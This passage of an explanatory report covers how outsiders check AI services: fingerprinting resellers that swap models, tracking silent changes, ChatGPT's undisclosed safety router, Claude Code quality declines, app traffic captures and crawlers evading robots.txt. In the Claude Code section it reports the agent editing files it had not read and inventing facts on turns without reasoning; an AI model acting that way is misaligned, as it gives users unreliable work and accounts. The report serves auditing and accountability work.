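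Zhang and colleagues searched the published code of research papers and found 17 such services, which 187 papers had used. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. If a service substitutes models, a paper may report another model's results as GPT-5's without its authors or readers knowing.

Between September and December 2025, the group tested eight models at each of three services, or 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a model fingerprinting method that sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with a database of known models to find the closest match. At 11 endpoints (45.83 percent), the closest match was not the advertised model. At three more, the match was correct, but the answers were unusually far from those of the official endpoint.

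Six of the 11 mismatches are consistent with a provider cutting costs. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. One sold as GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, and one sold as DeepSeek-Chat looked like a small Gemma model. Two sold as DeepSeek's reasoning model looked like its ordinary chat model.

The other five are harder to explain as fraud. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini looked like the more expensive GPT-5, and another sold as GPT-4o-mini looked like the full GPT-4o. Two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like its successor, and one sold as DeepSeek-Chat matched a particular release of a DeepSeek model. A reseller has little reason to supply a better model than the customer ordered, so some of these are probably fingerprinting or routing errors.

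Even the GPT-5 cases are doubtful. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the two suspicious endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33 percent when Zhang and colleagues ran it themselves. GLM-4-9B is therefore unlikely to have answered those questions. The services may have sent different requests to different models, or the fingerprint may have been wrong.

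Fingerprinting can also miss a large drop in accuracy. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services matched the right model but scored about 37 percent on a medical exam, compared with 83.82 percent for the official endpoint. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had switched off or sharply reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

Zhang and colleagues write that a mismatch "does not establish operator intent". A fingerprint gives only a probable match, and the operator may not know which model is answering. Eleven of the 17 services run on open-source software that can automatically redirect and retry requests, and a reseller can buy access from a dishonest supplier. The paper still uses the phrase "deceptive model claims" for endpoints that are sold under one model's name but look like another model, which sounds more accusatory than the evidence justifies. The results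 also cover only three of the services, which the researchers chose partly for their popularity.

### Fingerprints made of obscure facts

Published results differ on how reliable LLMmap is. In a controlled trial with three honest and three dishonest endpoints, Zhang and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 3 percent and a detection rate of 95 percent. But Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *KBF* that LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints. When they added ordinary business instructions and varied the temperature, LLMmap raised false alarms in 19 of 30 trials, and the two-sample test did so in 29 of 30.

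Fang and colleagues were promoting their own method, but their trials varied the settings more than the earlier trial did, and real resellers vary them too. If LLMmap's actual false-alarm rate is close to the one they found, several of the 11 mismatches in the reseller study could be false alarms.

Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting uses questions about obscure numerical facts, such as the length of a minor river. Every good model gives the right length for the Nile, so that question can't distinguish them. If the river is too obscure, a model gives a different number each time. The useful questions are in between. A model keeps giving the same answer to them, sometimes the same wrong answer, while other models answer differently. On these questions, four reference models repeated their own recorded answers 84 to 93 percent of the time, while other models gave those answers only 44 to 79 percent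 of the time.

An audit has three stages:

1. The auditor has the official model propose questions, asks them again with different instructions and settings, and keeps only those with stable answers.
2. The auditor asks the remaining questions once more to see how often the official model disagrees with itself. A statistical formula turns this into a cautious upper limit on its normal error rate.
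3. The auditor puts the same questions to the suspect endpoint and flags it if the number of mismatches would be unlikely even at that upper limit.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, 224 questions remained, and the official model gave inconsistent answers to 1.3 percent of them. The upper limit is about 4.4 percent, or ten mismatches. One reseller's endpoint had a mismatch rate of 13.4 percent, or about 30 mismatches, far more than chance would explain.

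The method detected all 155 substitutions in the main experiment, where every request went to another model of the same or a lower price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of honest endpoints, but a true false-alarm rate as high as 17 percent would produce the same result about one time in 20. A later round of 28 honest tests also produced no false alarms, which lowers the corresponding rate to about 7 percent for the two rounds together. In the trials with business instructions and varied temperatures, the method made no mistakes and detected all 60 substitutions.

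It is less sensitive to partial substitution than API-TAIL. In Fang and colleagues' simulations, it reached a 95 percent detection rate only when at least 15 to 55 percent of requests went to the substitute, depending on the pair of models. But the method needs no access to parameters, so it can test resellers of closed models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes another text-only test, IRIS, which uses requests for random output. It runs a small pilot to work out how many requests the audit needs, then estimates what share of requests goes to another model. In Fang and colleagues' trials with varied settings, it detected 48 of 60 substitutions and raised 6 false alarms in 30 honest tests.

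Fang and colleagues also tested 28 endpoints at six reselling platforms and flagged seven, two of which were close to the threshold. Six of the seven were versions of Claude. The strongest evidence came from seven platforms that sold the same Claude models at two prices. The cheaper version of Claude Opus 4.6 failed the test at five of them, and the more expensive version failed at only one. A quirk of a platform's software should affect both versions, so the cheaper one was probably running differently, though the difference could be in its settings and not the model.

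### How likely a flagged provider is to be cheating

In the Gemma experiments with long replies, API-TAIL had a detection rate of 1.00, and its false-alarm rate was 0.069 at the worst honest endpoint. This looks like an excellent test. But suppose an auditor uses it on 1,000 providers, of which 5 percent are cheating:

Cheating providers flagged: 50 × 1.00 = 50

Honest providers flagged: 950 × 0.069 = about 66

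Chance that a flagged provider is cheating: 50 ÷ (50 + 66) = about 0.43

Even if the test caught every cheating provider, more than half of the accusations would be false, though a pass would rule out cheating. With a detection rate of 0.69, the chance that a flagged provider is cheating would fall to about 0.34, and some cheating providers would pass.

The 5 percent figure is an assumption, because nobody knows the real share. The audits flagged between a quarter and a half of the endpoints they tested, but they counted differences of every kind, and the later two focused on resellers. If 25 percent of providers were cheating, a flag would be correct about 83 percent of the time.

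The false-alarm rate in this example is also higher than typical, because it comes from the worst of the nine honest Gemma endpoints. The average across the nine was about 0.009. At that rate, if 5 percent of providers were cheating, about 85 percent of flagged providers would be cheating. But none of the nine came from a provider known to add its own system prompt, so the average is too low for a market where many providers do.

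Whether repeating the test reduces false accusations depends on why honest providers get flagged. Suppose random variation in replies gives each honest provider a 6.9 percent chance of a false alarm on every test. Then only 0.5 percent of honest providers will fail twice in a row, and the probability that a provider flagged twice is cheating is about 0.92.

Now suppose that 6.9 percent of honest providers have a setting that always sets off the test, while the rest never do. The same 66 honest providers will fail every time, so the probability stays at 0.43 however often the auditor repeats the test. The provider with its own system prompt comes close to this, because API-TAIL flagged it in 99 percent of long-reply audits. An auditor would be wrong to count ten failures by such a provider as ten independent pieces of evidence.

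A better second step is to change the test. The auditor can run the reference copy with the suspected system prompt or penalty and see whether the difference disappears. The auditor can also ask obscure factual questions, which still worked well when Fang and colleagues varied the instructions. But two different tests can still share a weakness, so their results are not fully independent either.

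An honest provider could also dispel suspicion by proving which model it used. Cai and colleagues favour chips with a protected area that can certify which software and parameters are running. In one of their trials with many simultaneous requests, this reduced output by less than 3 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic announced FlashProve, which uses cryptography instead. According to InternetUA's *Платите за потужний ШІ, а отримуєте дешевший* (2026), the provider publishes a short digital fingerprint of the model's parameters. For each reply, it then creates a proof that a customer can check in seconds on an ordinary computer. The proof for a reply of 1,024 tokens is 19 megabytes. Both approaches need the provider's cooperation, and a provider that refuses may be hiding a substitution or just avoiding the expense.

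## User records and repeated tests: detecting unannounced changes in closed AI services

Customers of closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude have no reference copy to test against, but they can compare a service's current replies with its earlier ones. Someone who sent a fixed set of prompts in March and kept the replies can send the same prompts in April and look for differences. This requires records from before the change, but most people start keeping them only after they become suspicious.

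A company can also change a service's replies without changing the model's parameters, by altering the serving software, the hidden instructions or the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. It can therefore truthfully say that the model is the same even when customers are right that the service has got worse.

### Sending the same request every hour

Some services will return the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens, in the form of logarithms. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these to build a very cheap test. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. The probabilities fluctuate even between identical requests, so the test compares the averages from 24 requests with those from the next 24:

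S = average, over all tokens seen, of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

An S of 1 means a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The researchers flagged a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The survey covered 189 endpoints at ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. It found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The threshold for flagging a change was strict, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that nothing changed. In the laboratory, the method could often detect a single step of extra training, but a change that small may not meet the survey's threshold.

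The test can't identify the cause of a change. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. At least one of the 37 flags was probably trivial, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

Hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the two-sample test that Gao and colleagues used on open-weight models. But only 23 percent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI companies, returned probabilities.

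Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this problem by looking for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the reply. At temperature zero, a model normally starts every reply to a given prompt with the same word. When two words are nearly tied, tiny numerical differences between runs determine which one appears, and even a small change to the model can break the tie. The researchers try short random prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They send up to five of the kept prompts 50 times each to set a baseline, then three times each per day.

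Three identical answers don't prove that a tie has broken. If both words are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. It will do so on all five prompts about once in 1,000 days (0.25⁵). The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, or about 1,200 endpoint-days, so they could expect this to happen about once by chance. They therefore counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

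Eight endpoints met this standard. For one of them, Together AI's public list of changes confirmed that on 29 January the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The other seven have no such confirmation.

*You've Changed* (2025) proposes that developers run shared observatories to collect text from AI services and split the cost. Someone who noticed a problem could then look up last month's replies even if they hadn't saved any themselves.

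### How many repetitions a benchmark needs

A model's output can change without getting worse, so many testers track benchmark scores instead. In the best-known early attempt, in 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of ChatGPT's models and reported large declines on some tasks. As Chauvin and colleagues point out, these were openly different versions, so the study did not detect an unannounced change.

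The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised the study's measures. They noted that every number in its test of recognising primes was prime, so a model that switched from habitually answering "yes" to habitually answering "no" would appear to have lost an ability it never had. The study also counted some working code as a failure because the newer version of the model put formatting marks around it.

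Even a well-designed benchmark is noisy. If an AI agent normally solves a share p of its tasks, its score over n independent runs will fall within this margin of p about 95 percent of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For an agent that normally solves 58 percent, the results are:

| Runs | Time needed at 50 a day | Margin | Chance of detecting a real 5-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One day | ±14 points | 11% |
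| 350 | One week | ±5 points | 47% |
| 1,500 | One month | ±2.5 points | 97% |

These figures assume that the tester knows the normal score exactly. If the tester estimates it from an equal number of earlier runs, the margins grow by about 40 percent. But using the same tasks every day reduces the noise. Suppose the agent always solves 22 of 50 tasks, never solves 14, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 14. Its average is still 58 percent, but the daily margin is only about 7 points.

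### Daily trackers of Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. MarginLab, which says it has no ties to AI developers, tests it every day on part of SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks. According to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the project always uses the latest release of Claude Code. A falling score could therefore result from a change in the model or in the software around it.

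In late January 2026, the tracker showed a statistically significant fall of about 4 percent over the past month, according to a discussion copied by Frontpage. Readers objected to the daily results, whose threshold for significance was ±14 points. A co-author of SWE-bench, a related benchmark, thought the tracker was running about 50 tasks once a day and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times each. At 1,500 to 3,000 runs a day, the tracker could detect in one day a change that now takes a month to detect.

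Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, replied that the company had introduced a fault on 26 January and removed it on the 28th. The tracker seems to have detected a real fault, but that fault can hardly explain the whole decline. A three-day fault would have had to cut the daily score by about 40 points to lower the monthly average by 4. Some of the decline may have had another cause or been due to chance.

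A later tracker followed Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports that Claude Code's typical score rose from about 54 to 65 percent when Anthropic released Opus 4.7. This is a useful check on the method because the tracker detected a known change. The score then fell to 52 percent over about a week.

Brown calls the slide significant. But if each day's score came from 50 tasks, a single score of 52 would be at the edge of the normal range for an agent that averages 65. A week of low scores would be better evidence. Brown's error bars are 90 percent intervals, so about nine of the 95 days should fall outside them by chance. Brown also sells a service that makes it easy to switch between models, so Brown has a commercial reason to emphasise decline.

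Users' impressions can also be wrong. People may notice more flaws the longer they use a model, or give it harder work as they come to trust it. In the discussion on Frontpage, the developer of another AI product recalled announcing improvements that had not gone live, and users wrote in to praise them. Fixed tasks with automatic scoring avoid this problem, but they may not include the kind of work users are complaining about.

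### ChatGPT's safety router

A single user's records can be much more convincing than a benchmark if the service labels its replies. On 27 September 2025, a user reported on X that ChatGPT was diverting messages to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented. The name appeared in technical data sent with the replies. The next day, Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges and found the same name and a field showing that an "autoswitcher" had chosen the model.

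Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the routing on 28 September in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He wrote that OpenAI had started testing a system that could switch models for individual messages when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked, but The Decoder noted that users otherwise received no notice.

OpenAI had already announced part of this in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025. The company said it would "soon" route some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. It did not give a start date or name gpt-5-chat-safety, and Turley's description covered many more conversations than most readers would have expected from the example of acute distress.

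Lex's argument that the system contradicted OpenAI's stated policy goes too far, because the company never said that acute distress was the only trigger. But some of the diverted messages were clearly harmless, which supports the complaint that the routing was broader than users had been led to expect.

Lex also tried to find out what triggered the switch to the safety model. "Distil that last reply for me" went to the ordinary model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. (Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot.) This suggests that emotional or personal wording mattered, but it is only one pair. If every message had an even chance of being diverted regardless of wording, a pair would come out this way a quarter of the time. A proper test would use dozens of pairs, sent in random order in new conversations.

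The records were strong evidence of switching because the label came from OpenAI's own system. Similar records would be much weaker evidence that no switching was happening, since the company could remove the label or keep the same name for a different model.

### Claude's three bugs in 2025

Complaints about Claude's quality increased in August 2025. Willison wrote on 30 August that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, but that this time Anthropic had admitted to a fault lasting 56.5 hours. Anthropic then found more faults, and in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), published on 17 September, it traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs.

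One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up to handle much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The other two bugs disrupted the choice of tokens. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes excluded the most likely token.

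An outside tester could easily have missed the routing bug in its early weeks. The bug affected 0.8 percent of requests, so someone who sent 100 separate requests would have had a 45 percent chance of seeing no misrouted ones. A conversation that reached the wrong server also tended to stay there, so testing within one conversation would have been even less reliable. Thousands of users working on their own projects covered far more of the system.

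Comparing Claude's answers across providers would have helped locate the fault. Customers who used Claude through Google's cloud were almost unaffected, with fewer than 0.0004 percent of requests misrouted. A tester who found bad answers only when using Anthropic directly could have concluded that the model itself was probably fine. Finding the bugs still required access to Anthropic's servers and code.

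Even Anthropic's own evaluations did not pick up the decline, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. On its status page, in *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a worse model at busy times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company denied this, saying it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. The bugs it described do look accidental, since inserting Thai characters would not save money. But an explanation of one bad month cannot establish that the company never lowers quality for those reasons.

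### Claude Code's decline in spring 2026

Claude Code stores transcripts on the user's computer, so users have a record of what the agent did and when. On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint that the product had become unusable for complex engineering, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik.

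*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted by benvanik (2026), analyzes 234,760 actions in 6,852 session files. Claude itself wrote the report. The agent read 6.6 files for every edit between 30 January and 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 percent.

Chance cannot explain a change of that size over thousands of edits, but a change in usage might. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, spread over ten projects. Monthly requests to the model rose from about 1,500 to 119,000. The percentages imply that the early period contains only about 1,200 edits and the later one nearly 15,000. Most of the January logs were also lost. Rerunning a few February tasks from the same starting files would have distinguished a change in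 Claude from a change in the work.

Some of the report's other findings are weaker. A script for catching unfinished work went off 173 times after 8 March and never before. But according to the report, each phrase the script looks for was added after an incident, so the script may not have existed in the earlier period.

The report also concludes that Claude's reasoning had become sensitive to load, because its estimated length varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day, up from 2.6-fold. The larger figure depends on an hour with only 13 samples. Excluding the two hours with 50 samples or fewer reduces it to 2.6-fold.

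Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that a setting blamed in the report hid the model's reasoning without reducing it. He named two other changes that could have mattered. On 9 February, Claude began setting the length of its own reasoning, and in early March the default effort level fell to medium.

A few hours later, after reading five transcripts from another user, bcherny wrote that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. Five transcripts are a small sample, but they contained information users could not check themselves.

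In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company attributed the complaints to three changes and said that direct access to the model through its API was unaffected. The daily trackers would have had difficulty detecting most of this:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | What 50 benchmark tasks a day could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | A drop of several points, if the tracker used the default |
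| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing, if each task ran without a long break |
| Instruction to keep answers short, which cost 3 percent on one evaluation | 16 to 20 April | Probably nothing, since 200 runs have a margin of about ±7 points |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says that the symptoms in the user analysis align closely with these causes, but the dates fit less well. The number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the earliest of the three changes. The 9 February change, which Anthropic did not list, fits better. But the ratio had also dropped sharply the week before that change, so part of the decline probably came from the user's own work.

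InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in Claude Code after Anthropic said it had removed the harmful one. Users can check this kind of claim directly if they can read the instructions. But the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the word limits Anthropic said it had withdrawn, so they do not show that the company failed to remove those limits.

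The company's motive is harder to check. Anthropic wrote that it "never intentionally" degrades its models, and told Fortune (2026) that the problems had specific technical causes. Two of the three changes did harm that it apparently had not expected. It made the third change, lowering the default effort, deliberately and announced it in the product. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence but much less delay. Lower effort also uses less computing, and some users suspected that this was the real reason. No outside measurement could show whether Anthropic wanted to shorten delays or save computing, because the change does both.

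## Traffic captures and server logs: checking what AI products send and collect

Claude Code's transcripts show users what the agent did on their own computers, but not what the software sent elsewhere. People can learn some of this by recording the network traffic that leaves a device they own. Website owners also have server logs, which list every visitor, including crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and AI companies.

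### Reading an app's traffic

Apps encrypt most of what they send, but someone who records the traffic at a home router can still see which servers an app contacts, how much data goes each way and when. This is sometimes enough to cast doubt on a claim. If a company promises that its assistant runs entirely on the phone, a burst of outgoing data after every question suggests otherwise. The amount of data also limits what the app could have sent. An app that sends two kilobytes in an hour cannot be uploading an hour of recorded speech, or even a transcript of it.

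To read the content, researchers send the traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the device and the internet. A device normally trusts a server only if a recognised authority has vouched for it with a digital certificate. The researcher adds a new certificate to the device's trusted list so that the proxy can pose as each server, decrypt what the app sends, record it and pass it on. Some apps reject certificates added this way, but a researcher can then attach a tool to the running app and read the data just before the app encrypts it.

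A capture covers one version of an app and the actions the researcher took. It can show that the app sent a health record, but it can't rule out that the app would send one in another version or from another account.

### The DeepSeek app

NowSecure (2025), which sells app testing, ran DeepSeek's app on real devices in early 2025, when the app topped Apple's download chart. On first launch, the app sent registration and device details without encryption, so someone monitoring the network could read them. DeepSeek had switched off an Apple protection that normally prevents this. NowSecure's Hoog told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the app also tracked the device's name, which on many iPhones includes the owner's name.

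NowSecure listed the exposure of users' prompts among the risks. But the unencrypted requests it published contain only device and registration data, and the app's address for chats used encryption.

The app also sent data to Volcengine, a cloud platform that belongs to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. One Volcengine address led to a server in the United States, registered to an American telecommunications company. A server's location doesn't show who controls it or where the data goes next, so an analyst who checked only the location could not have known whether the data stayed in the United States.

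None of this clearly contradicted DeepSeek's privacy policy, which disclosed that user data went to China. South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found a more serious mismatch. DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean stores in February after investigators detected silent requests to ByteDance servers, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. On 24 April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent user data abroad without proper consent. The data went to four companies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

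Volcano Engine, the company that runs Volcengine, received the text of users' prompts as well as device, network and app data. Newsio's *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data to China and the U.S* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had not disclosed the transfers. It adds that the South Korean commission described Volcano Engine as a ByteDance affiliate but a separate legal entity, so the finding does not show that ByteDance itself read the prompts.

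The commission also checked DeepSeek's claim that it did not collect personal information from children under 14, a check that required no traffic capture. DeepSeek's sign-up process had no age check, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The company added one during the investigation.

The Express Tribune's *South Korea accuses China's DeepSeek of transferring data without consent* reports that DeepSeek told the commission it had sent the data to improve the user experience and had stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine by 10 April. A researcher could partly test whether it has stopped by typing a distinctive phrase into the app and searching the decrypted traffic to Volcano Engine for it. But DeepSeek could also forward prompts from its own servers, and that traffic would never pass through the user's device.

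### AI assistants in the browser

Browser assistants are extensions that summarise web pages and answer questions about them, so they can read whatever the user has open, including pages behind a login. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) tested ten popular assistants for Google's Chrome browser. They used a decrypting proxy and visited 20 websites with each assistant. Ten of the sites were public, such as Wikipedia, and ten were private, such as a university health portal and the American tax agency's website. On each site, the researchers asked the assistant for a summary and then asked it a follow-up question.

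The Chrome store requires developers to disclose what their extensions collect. Several disclosures did not match the traffic:

| Extension | Data disclosed in the Chrome store | What the traffic contained |
|---|---|---|
| Harpa | Personal information, activity, browsing history and page content | Entire pages from all 20 sites |
| Merlin | Personal information and location | Page content, text typed into forms, and questions sent to Google Analytics |
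| Perplexity | None | Users' questions and the addresses of pages |
| Sider | Personal information and page content | Page content, and user and chat identifiers sent to Google Analytics |

Merlin's case is the most troubling because it captured a Social Security number that a researcher entered in a form on the tax agency's site. Merlin's disclosure did not mention page content.

Harpa also stated in the store that "we do not collect or sell userdata". Vekaria and colleagues found that Harpa had sent health records, student records and private messages to its servers, and they call this a clear violation of its stated practices. Harpa's own list of disclosures also contradicts the statement. The company might have meant that it did not keep the data, but most users would not read "collect" that way.

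Perplexity's extension was the most private of the ten, according to the researchers. When asked for a summary, it sent only the page's address, and Perplexity's server then tried to fetch the page itself. The server could not log in as the user, so it could not retrieve pages that required the user's login. But the extension sent every question to the company, so "none" was still a poor description.

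The transfers are less surprising than the disclosures, because nine of the ten assistants sent requests through their developers' servers, which generally need the content of a private page to summarise it. Vekaria and colleagues also found no sign that any assistant monitored scrolling or clicking when the user was not using it, although two responded automatically to Google searches.

Their legal conclusions are weaker than their measurements. They say collecting health records without proper consent clearly violates HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. But HIPAA mainly binds health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it may not cover an extension that a patient chooses to install.

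### Amazon's advertising claims about Alexa

Amazon had said that it did not use Alexa voice recordings to target advertising. A traffic capture can show that a speaker contacted Amazon, but not how Amazon used what it received. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022) therefore also examined the advertising. The researchers created artificial users who talked to Amazon's Echo speakers about particular interests, such as dating. They visited websites as those users and recorded how much advertisers bid to show each user an ad.

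Some bids were up to 30 times as high as those for comparison users. This is good evidence that activity on the speaker affected advertising. It does not prove that Amazon's statement was literally false, because the statement covered only voice recordings, and the company could have used transcripts or a list of the Alexa apps each user had installed.

### How websites identify a crawler

A website owner can tell crawlers which pages to avoid in a file called robots.txt. Two lines, "User-agent: *" and "Disallow: /", ask all crawlers to avoid the entire site. The file cannot enforce this request. According to *terms.txt* (2026), robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers were almost nonexistent in April 2023. A year later, they covered more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites in the web text collections studied.

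To find out whether a company obeys the file, the owner first has to work out which visits are the company's. *FP-Agent* (2026) describes the main kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | How a site checks it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | Reads the "user agent", a text field in each request | Any program can give any name |
| Address range | Compares the visitor's internet address with a list the company publishes | The company may also use addresses that are not on the list |
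| Cryptographic signature | Verifies the signature with a key the company publishes | A crawler can simply leave requests unsigned |

A valid signature is strong evidence of who sent a request, because only someone with the company's secret key could have produced it. But an unsigned request could come from anyone. AI agents that browse the web are particularly hard to recognise. Many run in an ordinary Chrome-type browser, and *FP-Agent* notes that their names and addresses can make them indistinguishable from human visitors.

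A decoy site avoids some of these problems. The tester registers a new domain, publishes text that exists nowhere else, bans crawlers in robots.txt and tells nobody the address. The tester then asks an AI product about the site. If the answer contains the text, some program must have fetched the page, and the server log should show the time of the request and how the program identified itself.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

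Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites, used decoys to test Perplexity, an AI search service. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity was still reading their pages after they banned it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared crawlers.

Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes the test, published on 4 August:

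1. Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that nobody could easily discover.
2. It banned all crawlers in robots.txt and added firewall rules to block Perplexity's declared ones.
3. It asked Perplexity about the domains and received detailed answers about their content.
4. In the traffic, it found requests that appeared to come from Chrome on a Mac, sent from changing addresses outside Perplexity's published range.

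Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's crawler read robots.txt and stopped, and no other crawler visited afterward. When Cloudflare removed the robots.txt ban but showed a block page, the crawler stopped again.

Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity's declared crawler made 20 to 25 million requests a day and its undeclared crawler made 3 to 6 million, across tens of thousands of domains.

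Perplexity said that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only for specialised tasks that produced fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that its assistant fetches a page to answer a user's question, whereas a traditional crawler collects millions of pages in advance.

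Cloudflare's traffic estimate is at least 66 times Perplexity's figure. Cloudflare says it recognised the undeclared crawler using "a combination of machine learning and network signals", but it did not explain the method in enough detail for outsiders to check it. If traffic from other BrowserBase customers looks similar, Cloudflare may have mistaken it for Perplexity's, and the estimate could be far too high.

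But a wrong estimate would not explain how Perplexity could describe pages on unlisted domains. Perplexity also acknowledged sending some requests through BrowserBase, and those requests could arrive under another identity.

The argument about user requests is stronger. Cloudflare's own questions prompted the visits to the decoys, so the test does not show that Perplexity was secretly collecting pages in bulk. People can reasonably disagree about whether robots.txt should apply when an assistant opens one page for one user. However, the OpenAI crawler in Cloudflare's test also fetches pages for users, and it obeyed the ban. A user's request also does not explain why a visitor would identify itself as Chrome after the site had blocked its declared name.

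Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells tools for blocking crawlers and promoted them in the same post. Perplexity, a Cloudflare customer, accused Cloudflare of seeking publicity. But the decoy test is easy to repeat, and *Perplexity AI Is Lying about Their User Agent* quotes a website owner who also found Perplexity loading pages without its declared name or addresses.

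Perplexity's crawler for user requests now has a published signature key, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Perplexity-User*. Websites can use the key to confirm that a signed visit is genuine, but it won't help them find undeclared visits.

### Tracing an answer to a particular visitor

Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity was partly about which requests had supplied Perplexity's answers. A tester can investigate this by serving each visitor a slightly different page. One crawler might receive a page where Alice comes from New York, and another a page where she comes from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later gives Los Angeles as the answer, the information probably came through the second crawler.

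For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites. Each page had ten details that changed from visitor to visitor, such as a name or a town. The researchers left the sites online for two months before questioning 22 chatbots in March and April 2026. They counted a match only if a chatbot repeated at least two details from the same visitor's version.

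This rule matters because chatbots sometimes make things up. The smallest set of possible details had 4,761 values, and an average site had 592 distinct visitors. If a chatbot picked a value from that set at random, it would match some visitor's version about 12 percent of the time:

592 ÷ 4,761 = 0.12

The chance that two random values would both match the same visitor's version is only about 1 in 38,000:

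592 ÷ 4,761² = 0.000026

Eighteen of the chatbots repeated enough details to trace. Six of them, including Grok and Kimi, returned details that the sites had shown only to visitors that identified themselves as ordinary browsers. Kimi's details seemed to come through a series of different browser identities.

Ten chatbots returned content that the sites had shown to a search engine's crawler. The chatbot's company often had no connection with the search engine. Perplexity, for example, returned details that the sites had shown to Google's crawler. Those visits came from Google's network, so Perplexity was probably using Google's search results, not impersonating Google. A website owner who blocks every Perplexity crawler could therefore still find the site's content in Perplexity's answers.

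Seiden and colleagues did not link Perplexity to any visitor posing as an ordinary browser. This doesn't refute Cloudflare's claim, because they did not block Perplexity's declared crawlers at the network level, and Perplexity may have changed its methods since 2025.

### How often crawlers obey robots.txt

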